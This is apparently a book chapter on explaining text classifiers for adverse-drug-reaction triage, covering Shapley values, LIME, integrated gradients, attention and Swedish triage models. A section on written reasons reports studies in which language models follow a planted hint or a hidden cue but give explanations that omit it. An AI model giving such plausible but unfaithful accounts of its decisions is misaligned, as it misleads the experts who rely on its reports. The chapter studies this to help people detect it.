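$F$ is the set of all words in the report, $S$ is a set of words added before word $i$, and $v(S)$ is the probability when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$.

With two words there are only two orders:

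| Order | Credit to "drug A" | Credit to "hospital" |
|---|---|---|
| "drug A", then "hospital" | 0.06 − 0.50 = −0.44 | 0.33 − 0.06 = +0.27 |
| "hospital", then "drug A" | 0.33 − 0.89 = −0.56 | 0.89 − 0.50 = +0.39 |
| Average | −0.50 | +0.33 |

The averages add up to −0.17, exactly the change from 0.50 to 0.33. Deleting one word at a time measures only the effect a word has when it is added last. Averaging over orders also solves the paracetamol problem. Whichever name is added first accounts for the full −0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each averages −0.3.

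The averages are also the coefficients of the unweighted regression. This always happens with two words but generally not with more. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived the weights that make a linear regression return Shapley values for any number of words $M$. A variant that keeps $k$ words gets the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

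The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty text, which forces the explanation to match the classifier on both. In a 100-word report, the variants missing exactly one word get 25 times as much total weight as the variants that keep exactly half the words. The variants that keep only one word get the same high total, whereas LIME's kernel gives them almost no weight.

Lundberg and Lee also showed that, among explanations that add up one score per word, only Shapley values have three desirable properties. The scores sum to the prediction (local accuracy), an absent word scores zero (missingness), and a word's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every context (consistency). LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy or consistency.

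These properties don't determine which output to explain, such as the probability or the log-odds. In the example, each word contributes a fixed amount to the log-odds whatever other words are present, so one-word deletion, unweighted regression and Shapley values all give the same scores. Their scores for the probability differ only because the conversion from log-odds to probability is nonlinear. When two tools score the same report differently, an expert should first check whether both explain the same output.

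### What SHAP approximates

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is Lundberg and Lee's framework for estimating Shapley values for a classifier. A report with 30 distinct words has over a billion variants, so the software can only sample them. It also has to approximate what the classifier would predict if a word were missing, and deleting the word is only one way to do this.

Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the classifier's average prediction over all texts that contain the words in $S$. This definition can give a score to a word that the classifier ignores. Suppose the classifier relies only on the drug name and gives reports on drug A lower probabilities. If the word "tablet" occurs mostly in those reports, then reports that contain "tablet" get lower probabilities on average. "Tablet" would therefore receive a negative score, which would mislead an expert looking for shortcuts.

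SHAP usually treats the features as independent or replaces the missing ones with a neutral value, which avoids the problem with "tablet". For text, the neutral value is often a padding or mask symbol, so the baseline is a text full of blanks. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, point out that the meaning of the score depends partly on this choice, since a different baseline gives different Shapley values even if the computation is exact.

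A word-count model shows the effect. In such a model, Lundberg and Lee's formula multiplies a word's weight by the difference between its count in the report and its average count. In the earlier example, "paracetamol" had a weight of −3. If it occurs 0.1 times per report on average, one mention scores −3 × (1 − 0.1) = −2.7. An absent word can also get a score. If "hospital", with a weight of 2, occurs 0.2 times per report on average, its absence from a report scores 2 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.4. LIME cannot score absent words, because it only uses words in the text.

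### Words that act together or replace one another

One score per word cannot describe a combination. Mardaoui and Garreau studied a rule that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. For a review that contains all three words, the scores are:

| Word | One-word deletion | Shapley value | LIME (long text, wide kernel) |
|---|---|---|---|
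| "food" | 0 | 0.67 | about 0.7 |
| "about" | 0 | 0.17 | about 0.2 |
| "everything" | 0 | 0.17 | about 0.2 |

LIME and Shapley values find the right words, but their scores don't show that "about" has an effect only in combination with "everything". "About" would get the same score if it had a small effect of its own.

An influential word can also have a Shapley value of zero if its effect depends on the other words. Suppose a transformer gives a probability of 0.5 to a blank text or to "no need for" alone, 0.9 to "hospital" alone and 0.1 to "no need for hospital". Adding "hospital" to the blank text raises the probability by 0.4, but adding it to "no need for" lowers it by 0.4. The Shapley value of "hospital" averages these two changes, so it is zero.

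Lundberg and Lee used a similar case to argue for Shapley values. A sickness score was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of +1. When 30 people divided the credit for the score between the symptoms, their most common answer agreed much better with these values than with LIME's. But removing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5, while an expert who sees +1 next to "cough" might expect it to fall. Agreement with human intuition is therefore weak evidence that an explanation predicts the effect of an edit.

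*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) also scores groups of words. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" a positive score, while SPEX finds that the two words matter as a pair. It assumes that only a few combinations matter and chooses its deletions so that it can identify those few without testing every combination. For a text of 100 words and groups of up to five, this takes about 20,000 queries to the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. Important groups usually contain smaller important groups, so ProxySPEX fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs and reads the combinations from the trees. On film reviews of 256 to 512 words, it predicted a DistilBERT classifier's output on new variants of the reviews better than single-word scores did, which stopped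 improving as the number of queries grew.

Repeated and equivalent words also make scores harder to interpret. The default LIME software deletes all occurrences of a word together, so a repeated drug name gets one score. But "hospital" also gets one score, even if a report says that the patient went to hospital in March but did not need hospital treatment in April. Methods that treat each occurrence separately can distinguish the two, but they divide a drug name's influence among its mentions. Both approaches divide a drug's influence among its spelling variants and brand names. If any one of four names for a drug is enough to lower the probability by 0.6, each has a Shapley value of −0.15. An expert who sees only the highest-scoring words may then miss the strongest influence in the report. Adding up the scores of all names for the same drug would recover its total influence.

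### Variants that are not natural text

A classifier trained on complete reports may behave oddly on a report with half its words missing. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a large language model to fill the gaps. For each random choice of words to keep, the language model had to leave those words unchanged and write one fluent text around them. It wrote 20 variants per explanation, of which half were meant to preserve the classifier's label and half to change it.

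The evaluation compared the scores with words that people had highlighted as reasons for the correct label, using 50 texts from each of three datasets. The measure is the probability that a highlighted word scores higher than an unhighlighted one, which would be 0.5 for random scores. Partition SHAP is a version of SHAP that deletes groups of neighbouring words.

| Method | Film reviews | Toxic posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
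|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The improvement is large, but the test provides little evidence about finding shortcuts. It used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, and it compared the explanations with human judgement. If a triage classifier relies on a drug name, a faithful explanation should highlight that name, but doing so would lower its score on this test. LIME's low figures are also puzzling. If broken text only added noise, they would tend towards 0.5, so values as low as 0.26 suggest that something else in the comparison lowered LIME's scores.

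Fluent replacements can hide a shortcut. If the language model replaces "paracetamol" with "ibuprofen", a classifier with a false rule about over-the-counter drugs will return nearly the same probability, so the name will seem unimportant. Deleting the name may make the text unnatural, but it also removes the mention of an over-the-counter drug.

### Different scores on repeated runs

LIME and SHAP sample their variants at random, so two runs on the same report can give different scores. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured this for a BERT classifier on 500 restaurant reviews. They explained each review five times with different random seeds. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by weighted regression, gave these results:

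| Variants per review | Rank correlation between runs | Shared words in the top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |

With 200 variants, a common choice, two runs shared only one of their top five words on average. A slower method, which adds the words back in 25 random orders, reached a correlation of 0.84 but took 184 seconds per review. Rankings were less stable for longer reviews, and the decline was already clear at 20 word pieces. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to short phrases that strongly affect the label. Longer texts contain more of these phrases, so a small sample is less likely to cover them all. Safety reports are often much longer than 20 word pieces.

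The correlation probably overstates the danger for someone looking for a strong shortcut. Most words in a text have scores near zero, so their order will change between runs. A drug name that lowers the probability by 0.5 should stay near the top unless the sample is very small. The overlap in the top five is more worrying, because these are the words an expert sees.

Hwang and colleagues found similar instability on tables of personal and financial data when they varied the sample of records that SHAP used to fill in missing features. For one neural network on a large credit dataset, the top feature differed in 43% of pairs of runs. On two small datasets, the usual top feature stayed on top in 96–97% of runs. Rankings sometimes changed a lot even though the scores changed little, because small shifts can reorder features with similar scores. Confident predictions did not reliably have stable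 explanations, so an expert can't assume that the explanation for a report with a probability of 0.03 is trustworthy. Using a summarised set of records made the scores more repeatable but moved them further from those based on the full data, so repeatable scores can still be wrong.

LIME's stability also depends on the length of the input. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), which explains predictions about sequences of business events, stability fell as the sequences got longer, clearly for a neural network (a correlation of −0.66) and slightly for boosted trees (−0.16). Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores converge as the number of variants grows, but the number that guarantees this rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the words multiplies it by 512. This guarantee is very cautious, since the scores from 100 runs closely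 matched the theoretical values with only 5,000 variants and texts of about 30 distinct words.

Using more variants does not help if the explanation changes with the wording of the report. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) studies small edits chosen to alter LIME's explanation of a text, and cites earlier work in which such edits succeeded. People who report side effects do not choose their words to confuse LIME, so these experiments show a worst case.

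Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the ranking varies. For a triage classifier, an expert could count how often the drug name appears among the top words in, say, ten runs with different seeds. If it appears in two of the ten, the expert should increase the number of variants before drawing a conclusion.

### Cheaper estimates for large models

Repeating runs multiplies a computing time that is already long. A single run with 2,000 variants takes 33 seconds per case, so explaining the 58,934 cases that the French medicines agency counted in 2025 would take one processor 23 days. Large language models cost more per query. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that explaining 50 predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with 1,000 variants each would cost over $100.

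Grouping the words can save queries. *SCAR* (2025), a method for training language models, uses the SHAP software to compute Owen values, which extend Shapley values to players in fixed groups. The software needs far fewer queries because it evaluates only combinations that respect the grouping. If "no need for hospital" forms one group, the explanation can also show the effect of the whole phrase. The user has to choose the groups well, because a drug name grouped with "severe headache" would share that phrase's score.

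Yang and colleagues avoided querying the classifier about new texts. They computed reliable scores for a set of training texts, then trained a second BERT model to predict the scores from the words. Training on 5,000 texts was enough for accurate estimates, and each new explanation took less than 50 milliseconds. At that speed, the French cases would take about 50 minutes. Predicted scores are also the same on every run. But without querying the classifier, the second model can only apply patterns from its training texts. If few of those texts mention a particular drug, it may miss a shortcut that involves the drug's name.

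Liu and colleagues ran LIME and Kernel SHAP on a small, cheap language model and used the scores to explain an expensive one. They first tested, on a sample of texts, whether these scores predicted the expensive model's answers on variants of each text at least 90% as accurately as scores computed from the expensive model itself. When the two models gave different answers for a new text, they ran the explanation method on the expensive model instead. This reduced costs by up to 88%.

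These checks are too weak for a triage classifier with a rare shortcut. A general-purpose small model has not learned from a company's past reports, so it would not share the classifier's false rule about a few drug names. An average over many reports could still look good, because few of them mention those drugs. The two models could also agree that a report is non-serious, the classifier because of the drug name and the small model because the patient recovered within an hour. The explanation would then point to the recovery, and the shortcut would go unnoticed.

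## Scoring words from the model's gradients, and asking a model for its reasons

Deletion methods need hundreds or thousands of queries per report because they use only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Developers who have the model's parameters can use gradients instead, which usually takes far less computation. If the classifier is a generative language model, they can also ask it to explain its decision, but the explanation may not match what drove the decision.

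### Gradients and flat regions

A gradient is a slope, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. In the invented naive Bayes example, each word is a number, 1 if the report contains it and 0 if it does not. Lowering the number for "drug A" from 1 to 0.99 raises the probability of "serious" from 0.3333 to 0.3395. The probability rises by 0.0062 when the input falls by 0.01, so the gradient is about −0.62. Neural network software calculates the gradients for all inputs in one pass, using the same procedure as in training.

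A gradient describes only a tiny change, so it can miss the effect of removing a word altogether. In the earlier word-count example, a report on paracetamol, jaundice and a hospital visit scored 0.38 when the drug name had a weight of −3, and the gradient for the name was −0.71. With a weight of −6, the report scored 0.03 and the gradient shrank to −0.17, although deleting the name would raise the probability to 0.92. The probability curve is almost flat near 0 and 1, so a plain gradient understates shortcuts that are strong enough to push a serious report's score close to 0.

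### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with flat regions by averaging the gradient along a path. The path starts at a baseline, a neutral input such as a text with no words, and runs in a straight line to the real report. All the words fade in together, so halfway along the path each has a value of 0.5. The score of feature $i$ is

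$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the report, $x'$ is the baseline, $F$ is the model's output, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the report. The fraction is the gradient at one point on the path, and the integral averages it over the whole path. The score is the average gradient multiplied by the change in the feature. For the paracetamol name with a weight of −6, the score is −0.70 instead of −0.17.

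In practice, software averages the gradient over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

The exact scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output for the report and the output for the baseline. This property is called completeness, and we can check whether $m$ is large enough by comparing the sum of the approximate scores with that difference. In the naive Bayes example, the difference is −0.167, and the scores add up to −0.154 with one step and −0.161 with two. The outputs of real networks curve more sharply, and Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to get within 5% of the difference. Passing this check shows that the total is right, but not that the method has divided it sensibly among the words.

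The example shows how much room that leaves. The baseline is a text with no words:

| Method and scale | "drug A" | "hospital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, log-odds | −2.77 | +2.08 | −0.69 |
| Integrated gradients, probability | −0.67 | +0.50 | −0.17 |
| Shapley values, probability | −0.50 | +0.33 | −0.17 |

On the log-odds scale, each word has a constant gradient, so the scores equal the weights. On the probability scale, integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same signs and total but different sizes. Integrated gradients follows a straight path along which the two words largely cancel out, so the probability only moves from 0.50 to 0.33, where the curve is steep. Shapley values also use the texts that contain one word without the other. Those texts have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.89, where the curve is flatter, so each word's score is smaller in size.

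Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the same output differently, and neither division is the correct one. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. If the baseline is 0 and 0 and the input is 1 and 3, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the 1, because raising the other number makes no difference. Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these results somewhat subjective. An expert should therefore not compare the size of a drug name's score between tools.

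Integrated gradients has two practical advantages over LIME and SHAP. It needs no random sampling, so repeated runs on the same report give the same scores, and it often needs only a few hundred gradient calculations. It can also expose shortcuts. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorted questions by the kind of answer they required, and found that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

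Later variants change the path or the baseline. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several, including one that chooses path points with low gradients. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) moves one word at a time from a mask token to its real value and holds the rest of the text fixed. By completeness, the word's score before any rescaling is the change in output when a mask replaces it. In the naive Bayes example, this gives −0.56 and +0.27, the same scores as deleting one word at a time. The variant therefore has the same weakness as one-word deletion when either of two drug names is enough to change the prediction.

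### From word pieces to words

A transformer represents each word piece as an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers, and integrated gradients scores each number. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) defines a piece's score as a dot product, found by multiplying each number's change from the baseline by its average gradient and adding up the results.

The scores of a word's pieces are then added to give a score for the word. Suppose a model splits "paracetamol" into "para", "ceta" and "mol", with scores of −1.9, +0.4 and −1.2. Shown separately, the middle piece seems to push the report towards "serious", but the contribution of the whole name is the sum, −2.7. Adding keeps the total equal to the difference in the model's output between the report and the baseline, whereas averaging would shrink the scores of rare drug names, which tend to split into more pieces. Dürlich, Bergman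 and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability for NLP in Pharmacovigilance*, used this sum for Swedish adverse event reports, which let them compare models that split words differently.

### Choosing a baseline

An attribution score explains why the output for a report differs from the output for the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-zero embedding as the baseline. No real word has this embedding, but they reasoned that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small values.

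Two other candidates for the baseline are the padding token, which fills up short texts to a fixed length, and the mask token, which hides words during the training of models such as BERT. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* argues for the mask. Training does not adjust the padding token's embedding, so it may lie close to some words and far from others, while the mask has replaced all kinds of words during training. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared the model's output for texts made up entirely of one token or the other. The output should be near zero if the baseline is neutral. With 100 tokens, it was 0.07 for the mask and 1.12 for padding. With a single token, it was about 1.4 for both, so even the mask isn't always neutral.

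Generative models that predict the next word usually have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that these models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. A developer can use an unknown-word token instead, but should first check the model's output for a text filled with that token. If the model already gives "non-serious" a high probability for that text, a shortcut that pushes reports towards "non-serious" may receive a low score on the probability scale.

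Expected gradients replaces the artificial baseline with real texts. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, defined it as the average of integrated gradients over many reference examples:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\;\alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

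For each term in the average, the software draws a reference $x'$ from the data $D$ and a random point $\alpha$ on the path between $x'$ and the report. The scores add up to the model's output for the report minus its average output for the references. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients in 17 of 18 benchmarks on synthetic data, usually by a small margin, while plain gradients often did little better than random scores.

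The references determine which question the scores answer. In the naive Bayes example, on the log-odds scale, a word's score is its weight multiplied by one minus the share of references that contain it:

| References | "drug A" | "hospital" | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with no words | −2.77 | +2.08 | Why does this report differ from a blank? |
| All training reports | −2.54 | +1.61 | Why does it differ from an average report? |
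| Reports on drug A only | 0 | +1.93 | Why does it differ from others on this drug? |

The references in the last row can hide a drug-name shortcut. If every reference contains the name, the name never changes along the path and scores zero, however strongly the model relies on it. References that mention only over-the-counter drugs could similarly hide a false rule about the whole category.

Real references also cause a problem in transformers, where the features are positions in the text. The method compares the fifth word piece of a report with the fifth piece of each reference, so a drug name's score reflects comparisons with many unrelated words. Averaging over many references reduces the influence of any one of them, but the texts along the path are still mixtures that no patient or doctor would write.

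### Attention weights as explanations

Transformers also produce attention weights, which look like ready-made word scores. When a layer updates one word piece, it uses these weights to average information from the others. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and displaying them takes almost no extra computation, so they were attractive as explanations.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention often disagreed with gradients and one-word deletion about which words were important, and that they could often find very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) repeated the test of different weights on medical text and also found unchanged predictions in most cases.

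Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that an explanation need not be the only possible one, and proposed further tests of whether a model's attention weights carry useful information. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that one of their own tests also produced alternative weights. After this dispute, attention remained a possible clue to how a model works, but not a reliable measure of which words drove a prediction.

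Most of these experiments used older networks with one attention mechanism, whereas a transformer has many, spread over its layers. Attention weights also have no sign, so a high weight on "paracetamol" does not show whether the name pushes the prediction towards "serious" or away from it. An expert looking for missed serious reports needs to know the direction.

### Scoring words for a generative model

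A developer can use a generative model as a classifier by asking it whether a report is serious. To apply an attribution method, the developer also needs a number that the method can attribute to the report's words. With access to the model's internals, this can be the log-odds of "serious" against "non-serious" as the next word, and both gradient and deletion methods work.

Deletion methods still work if the provider hides the model's internals but returns word probabilities. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes software that runs LIME, Kernel SHAP and simpler deletion on a chosen answer, and lets the developer group words into one feature. For services that return only text, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) describes a method that scores how similar the answer to each altered prompt is to the original answer. This score is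 coarse when the answer is a one-word label, because a deletion that lowers the probability of "non-serious" from 0.95 to 0.60 may leave the answer unchanged.

Some models write out their reasoning before giving the label. If the software keeps that reasoning fixed while it deletes words from the report, the label may depend mostly on a sentence the model wrote, such as one saying that the patient recovered quickly. The drug name could then score near zero even if it influenced that sentence. Generating the reasoning again for each variant of the report avoids this but takes much more compute.

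*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared nine ways of scoring words, including random scores, on a Llama and a Mistral model. Huang and Chan randomly blanked out word embeddings, with probabilities based on each method's scores, and measured how much the output changed. They also adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words. Without this adjustment, random scores looked better than most real methods in one test, because they kept about 80 words per text while integrated gradients kept 18.

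After the adjustment, keeping the words that integrated gradients scored highly preserved the output better than keeping random words. Removing those words was less informative. On two collections of film reviews, with two models each, integrated gradients beat random scores in only one of four comparisons. Huang and Chan used fewer steps (16) than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, so a rough approximation may explain part of this weakness. No method was best throughout, so it is worth trying more than one before ruling out a shortcut.

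### Do written reasons match what drives the answer?

Asking a model why it labelled a report "non-serious" is easier than any of these methods, but the reply can mislead. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not. A written reason that hides a shortcut may be both, for example if it leaves out the drug's name and cites the patient's quick recovery instead.

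*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Google's MedGemma, gave sound explanations for their answers to 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. The share was lowest for symptoms, at 19.2%, and highest for anatomy, at 31.8%.

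The other 77% of concepts may still have influenced the answers. As with the two names for paracetamol, removing one piece of evidence may change nothing if another is sufficient. The test also does not detect changes in probability that leave the final choice the same. But some answers may have changed by chance, since the models did not always give the same answer to an unaltered question. Chance could also help explain why Bolla and colleagues found more changes among wrong answers (39.8%) than among correct ones (21.2%), if the models were less consistent on the questions they got wrong.

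Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 questions. Removing the content of one stated reasoning step changed the answer about 10% of the time. Another of their tests is more relevant to shortcuts because they planted the influence themselves, by adding a hint that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, although they had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without hints. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. An expert reading those explanations would have had little chance of discovering the real cause.

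A hint that claims to give the answer influences a model more directly than a drug name does, so the rates may be different in triage. But the experiment shows that a model can write a medical argument for an answer without mentioning the hint that made it change its answer.

There is also evidence that written reasons contain real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes/no questions about matters such as heart disease and income. Other language models acted as the observers and predicted each answer with and without the explanation. The measure was

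$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it gains 9 of the 30 possible points, so the NSG (normalized simulatability gain) is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model has some information about its decisions that an outside observer lacks. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) supports this. Models trained to give set weights to different factors in a decision could report those weights fairly well, and further training improved their reports.

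However, an average gain does not protect against a particular shortcut. Mayne and colleagues found that between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers on both sides were equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. By analogy, a model might explain that it labels a report "non-serious" because the patient recovered at home, then change the label when someone replaces the drug's name.

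Attribution scores alone cannot establish whether a model's explanation reflects what influenced its answer. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) scored the words in a question twice, once for their influence on a Llama model's answer and once for their influence on its explanation. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 with a form of integrated gradients. Training improved the match, but gains under one attribution method did not carry over to the other. The result of such a comparison therefore depends partly on the method a developer chooses.

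Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) criticise deletion tests of written reasons more broadly in *From Plausible to Actionable*. A large model may change its answer because a comma is missing, or keep its answer after the evidence is deleted because it relies on general knowledge instead. They recommend measuring this variation rather than trusting a single run. A developer of a triage model could repeat the original prompt, try harmless rewordings, and then check whether changing the cited evidence alters the answer more often than repetition or rewording does.

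*Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance*, by the CIOMS working group, is consistent with this evidence. It describes written rationales as "language artifacts" that give no direct access to the model's computation and may be justifications after the fact. It suggests that organisations may prefer explanations linked to specific passages in a report or source document, and may require faithfulness tests before accepting written rationales as part of an audit trail. The links let a reviewer confirm that the report mentions a recovery at home, but they do not show that the recovery decided the label, because a model can quote an accurate passage and still rely on the drug's name.

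## From single explanations to a pattern across many reports

The word scores for one report explain only one prediction, and an expert can easily read too much into them. Suppose the classifier misses a serious report, and the explanation gives "paracetamol" a score of −0.5. With a neutral baseline, the scores in a missed report add up to a negative number, so at least one word must score below zero even if the classifier has learned no shortcut. An expert who suspects drug names will notice "paracetamol" and may overlook a dozen other words with similar scores. In the next report, "paracetamol" might score close to zero.

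A shortcut should show up as a pattern in the errors. In *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance*, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials Ball and Dal Pan (2022) suggest checking whether experts see any obvious pattern in the reports a system gets wrong, as a test of whether it could run without human review.

### From word scores to groups of reports

An expert can look for such a pattern as follows:

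1. Collect the classifier's errors, along with correct predictions to compare them with.
2. Explain all these reports with the same method, baseline and output.
3. Average the scores of each word over the reports that contain it.
4. Group related words, such as drug names, symptoms or text printed by the reporting form.
5. Compare the groups' scores and frequencies in correct and wrong predictions.
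6. Sort the reports by the suspect feature and compare recall.

Averaging removes some of the noise in single explanations, but only for words that occur often. A word that appears in one report has an average based on one score, so rare words tend to fill the top of a ranked list. Averaging can also hide the influence of a word such as "hospital", whose effect depends on its context, so the expert should also look at the spread of each word's scores.

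Grouping helps with rare words. In an earlier invented example, a classifier caught 168 of 180 serious reports on prescription drugs but only 2 of 20 on over-the-counter drugs. Suppose those 20 reports concern ten drugs, with two reports each. No single name occurs often enough to stand out, but together the ten names appear in 18 of the 30 missed reports.

The comparison of correct and wrong predictions should cover how often words occur as well as how they score. In the naive Bayes example, "drug A" contributes −2.77 to the log-odds of every report that contains it, so an expert who compared only average scores would find no difference between missed and caught reports. In the over-the-counter example, frequency reveals the problem, because the drug names appear in 60% of the serious reports the classifier missed and about 1% of those it caught.

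Comparing recall shows whether the pattern matters in practice, but small groups give uncertain results. If the classifier catches 2 of 20 reports, its true recall for that group could be anywhere from about 3% to 30% (95% confidence interval), still far below the 93% for the other drugs. If it misses both reports on a single drug, its true recall for that drug could be as high as 66%. An expert who tries many groupings will also find some low figures by chance, so it is safer to find the group in one batch of reports and measure its recall in another.

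### The Swedish triage classifiers

Sweden's Medical Products Agency has carried out most of this procedure on real safety reports. People who send the agency a report answer a multiple-choice question about whether the reaction led to death, hospitalisation or another serious outcome. The agency uses the answers to decide which reports to read first, but senders sometimes describe a serious reaction without ticking the matching box. The agency uses classifiers to look for such reports, based only on the list of reactions and the free-text description.

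Bergman, Dürlich and colleagues built the first version, described in *BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports* (2023). They developed four models on 14,985 reports from 2017 to 2020, of which 37% were serious, and tested them on 3,443 reports from the first half of 2021, excluding those on COVID-19 vaccines. The best model, AER-BERT, was a Swedish transformer given extra training on about 90,000 older reports. It had a recall of 66%, a precision of 80% and an F-measure of 0.72, compared with an F-measure of 0.63 for a word-count model with boosted decision trees. The extra training raised the average F-measure only from 0.751 to 0.755 over 100 random splits of the development data.

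Bergman and colleagues also asked two experienced assessors to classify 200 other reports using the same text that the models received. The assessors' F-measures were 0.77 and 0.78, compared with 0.74 for AER-BERT. They caught 77% and 74% of the reports officially labelled serious, while the model caught 66%. The model's performance was close to that of the assessors, but the assessors disagreed with the official label in at least a fifth of the reports. In several cases, the models and both assessors agreed with one another but not with the label.

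Dürlich and colleagues then trained four transformers on 11,988 reports and used another 2,997, the development set, to study explanations. They took the text from a database of original reports, because the earlier source had cut some reports short and mixed in comments by the agency's assessors. Such comments could have given away the label. Three of the models were versions of BERT, with earlier training on general Swedish text (KB-BERT), clinical text (SweDeClin-BERT) or old safety reports (AER-BERT). The fourth was GPT-SW3, a generative model with 1.3 billion parameters, to which they added a classification layer. On the 3,443 test reports, the results were:

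| Classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KB-BERT | 82% | 83% | 58% | 0.69 |
| SweDeClin-BERT | 81% | 89% | 51% | 0.65 |
| AER-BERT | 83% | 85% | 61% | 0.71 |
| GPT-SW3 | 82% | 79% | 65% | 0.71 |

All four models have almost the same accuracy, but they would behave differently in triage. Of the 1,170 serious reports, GPT-SW3 missed about 410 and SweDeClin-BERT missed about 570. But SweDeClin-BERT raised about 75 false alarms, compared with about 205 for GPT-SW3. These figures depend on the cut-off, so part of the difference might disappear if each model had its own cut-off.

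### Whether the classifiers rely on the same words

Dürlich and colleagues explained all 2,997 development reports with integrated gradients and expected gradients, then combined the scores into one global score for each of about 17,600 words. To compare two classifiers, they used Kendall's τ, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of word pairs that both classifiers rank in the same order, and $D$ is the number they rank in opposite orders (this simple form ignores ties). Identical rankings give a τ of 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. A τ of 0.34 means the classifiers agree on the order of 67% of the pairs.

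The researchers also trained ten copies of KB-BERT that differed only in their random seeds, to see how much of the disagreement came from chance. They calculated τ for all words and again for words matching a list of 47 fragments, such as those for "died", "epilepsy" and "clot". Before the agency had a classifier, its assessors used this list to search for serious reports among those marked non-serious.

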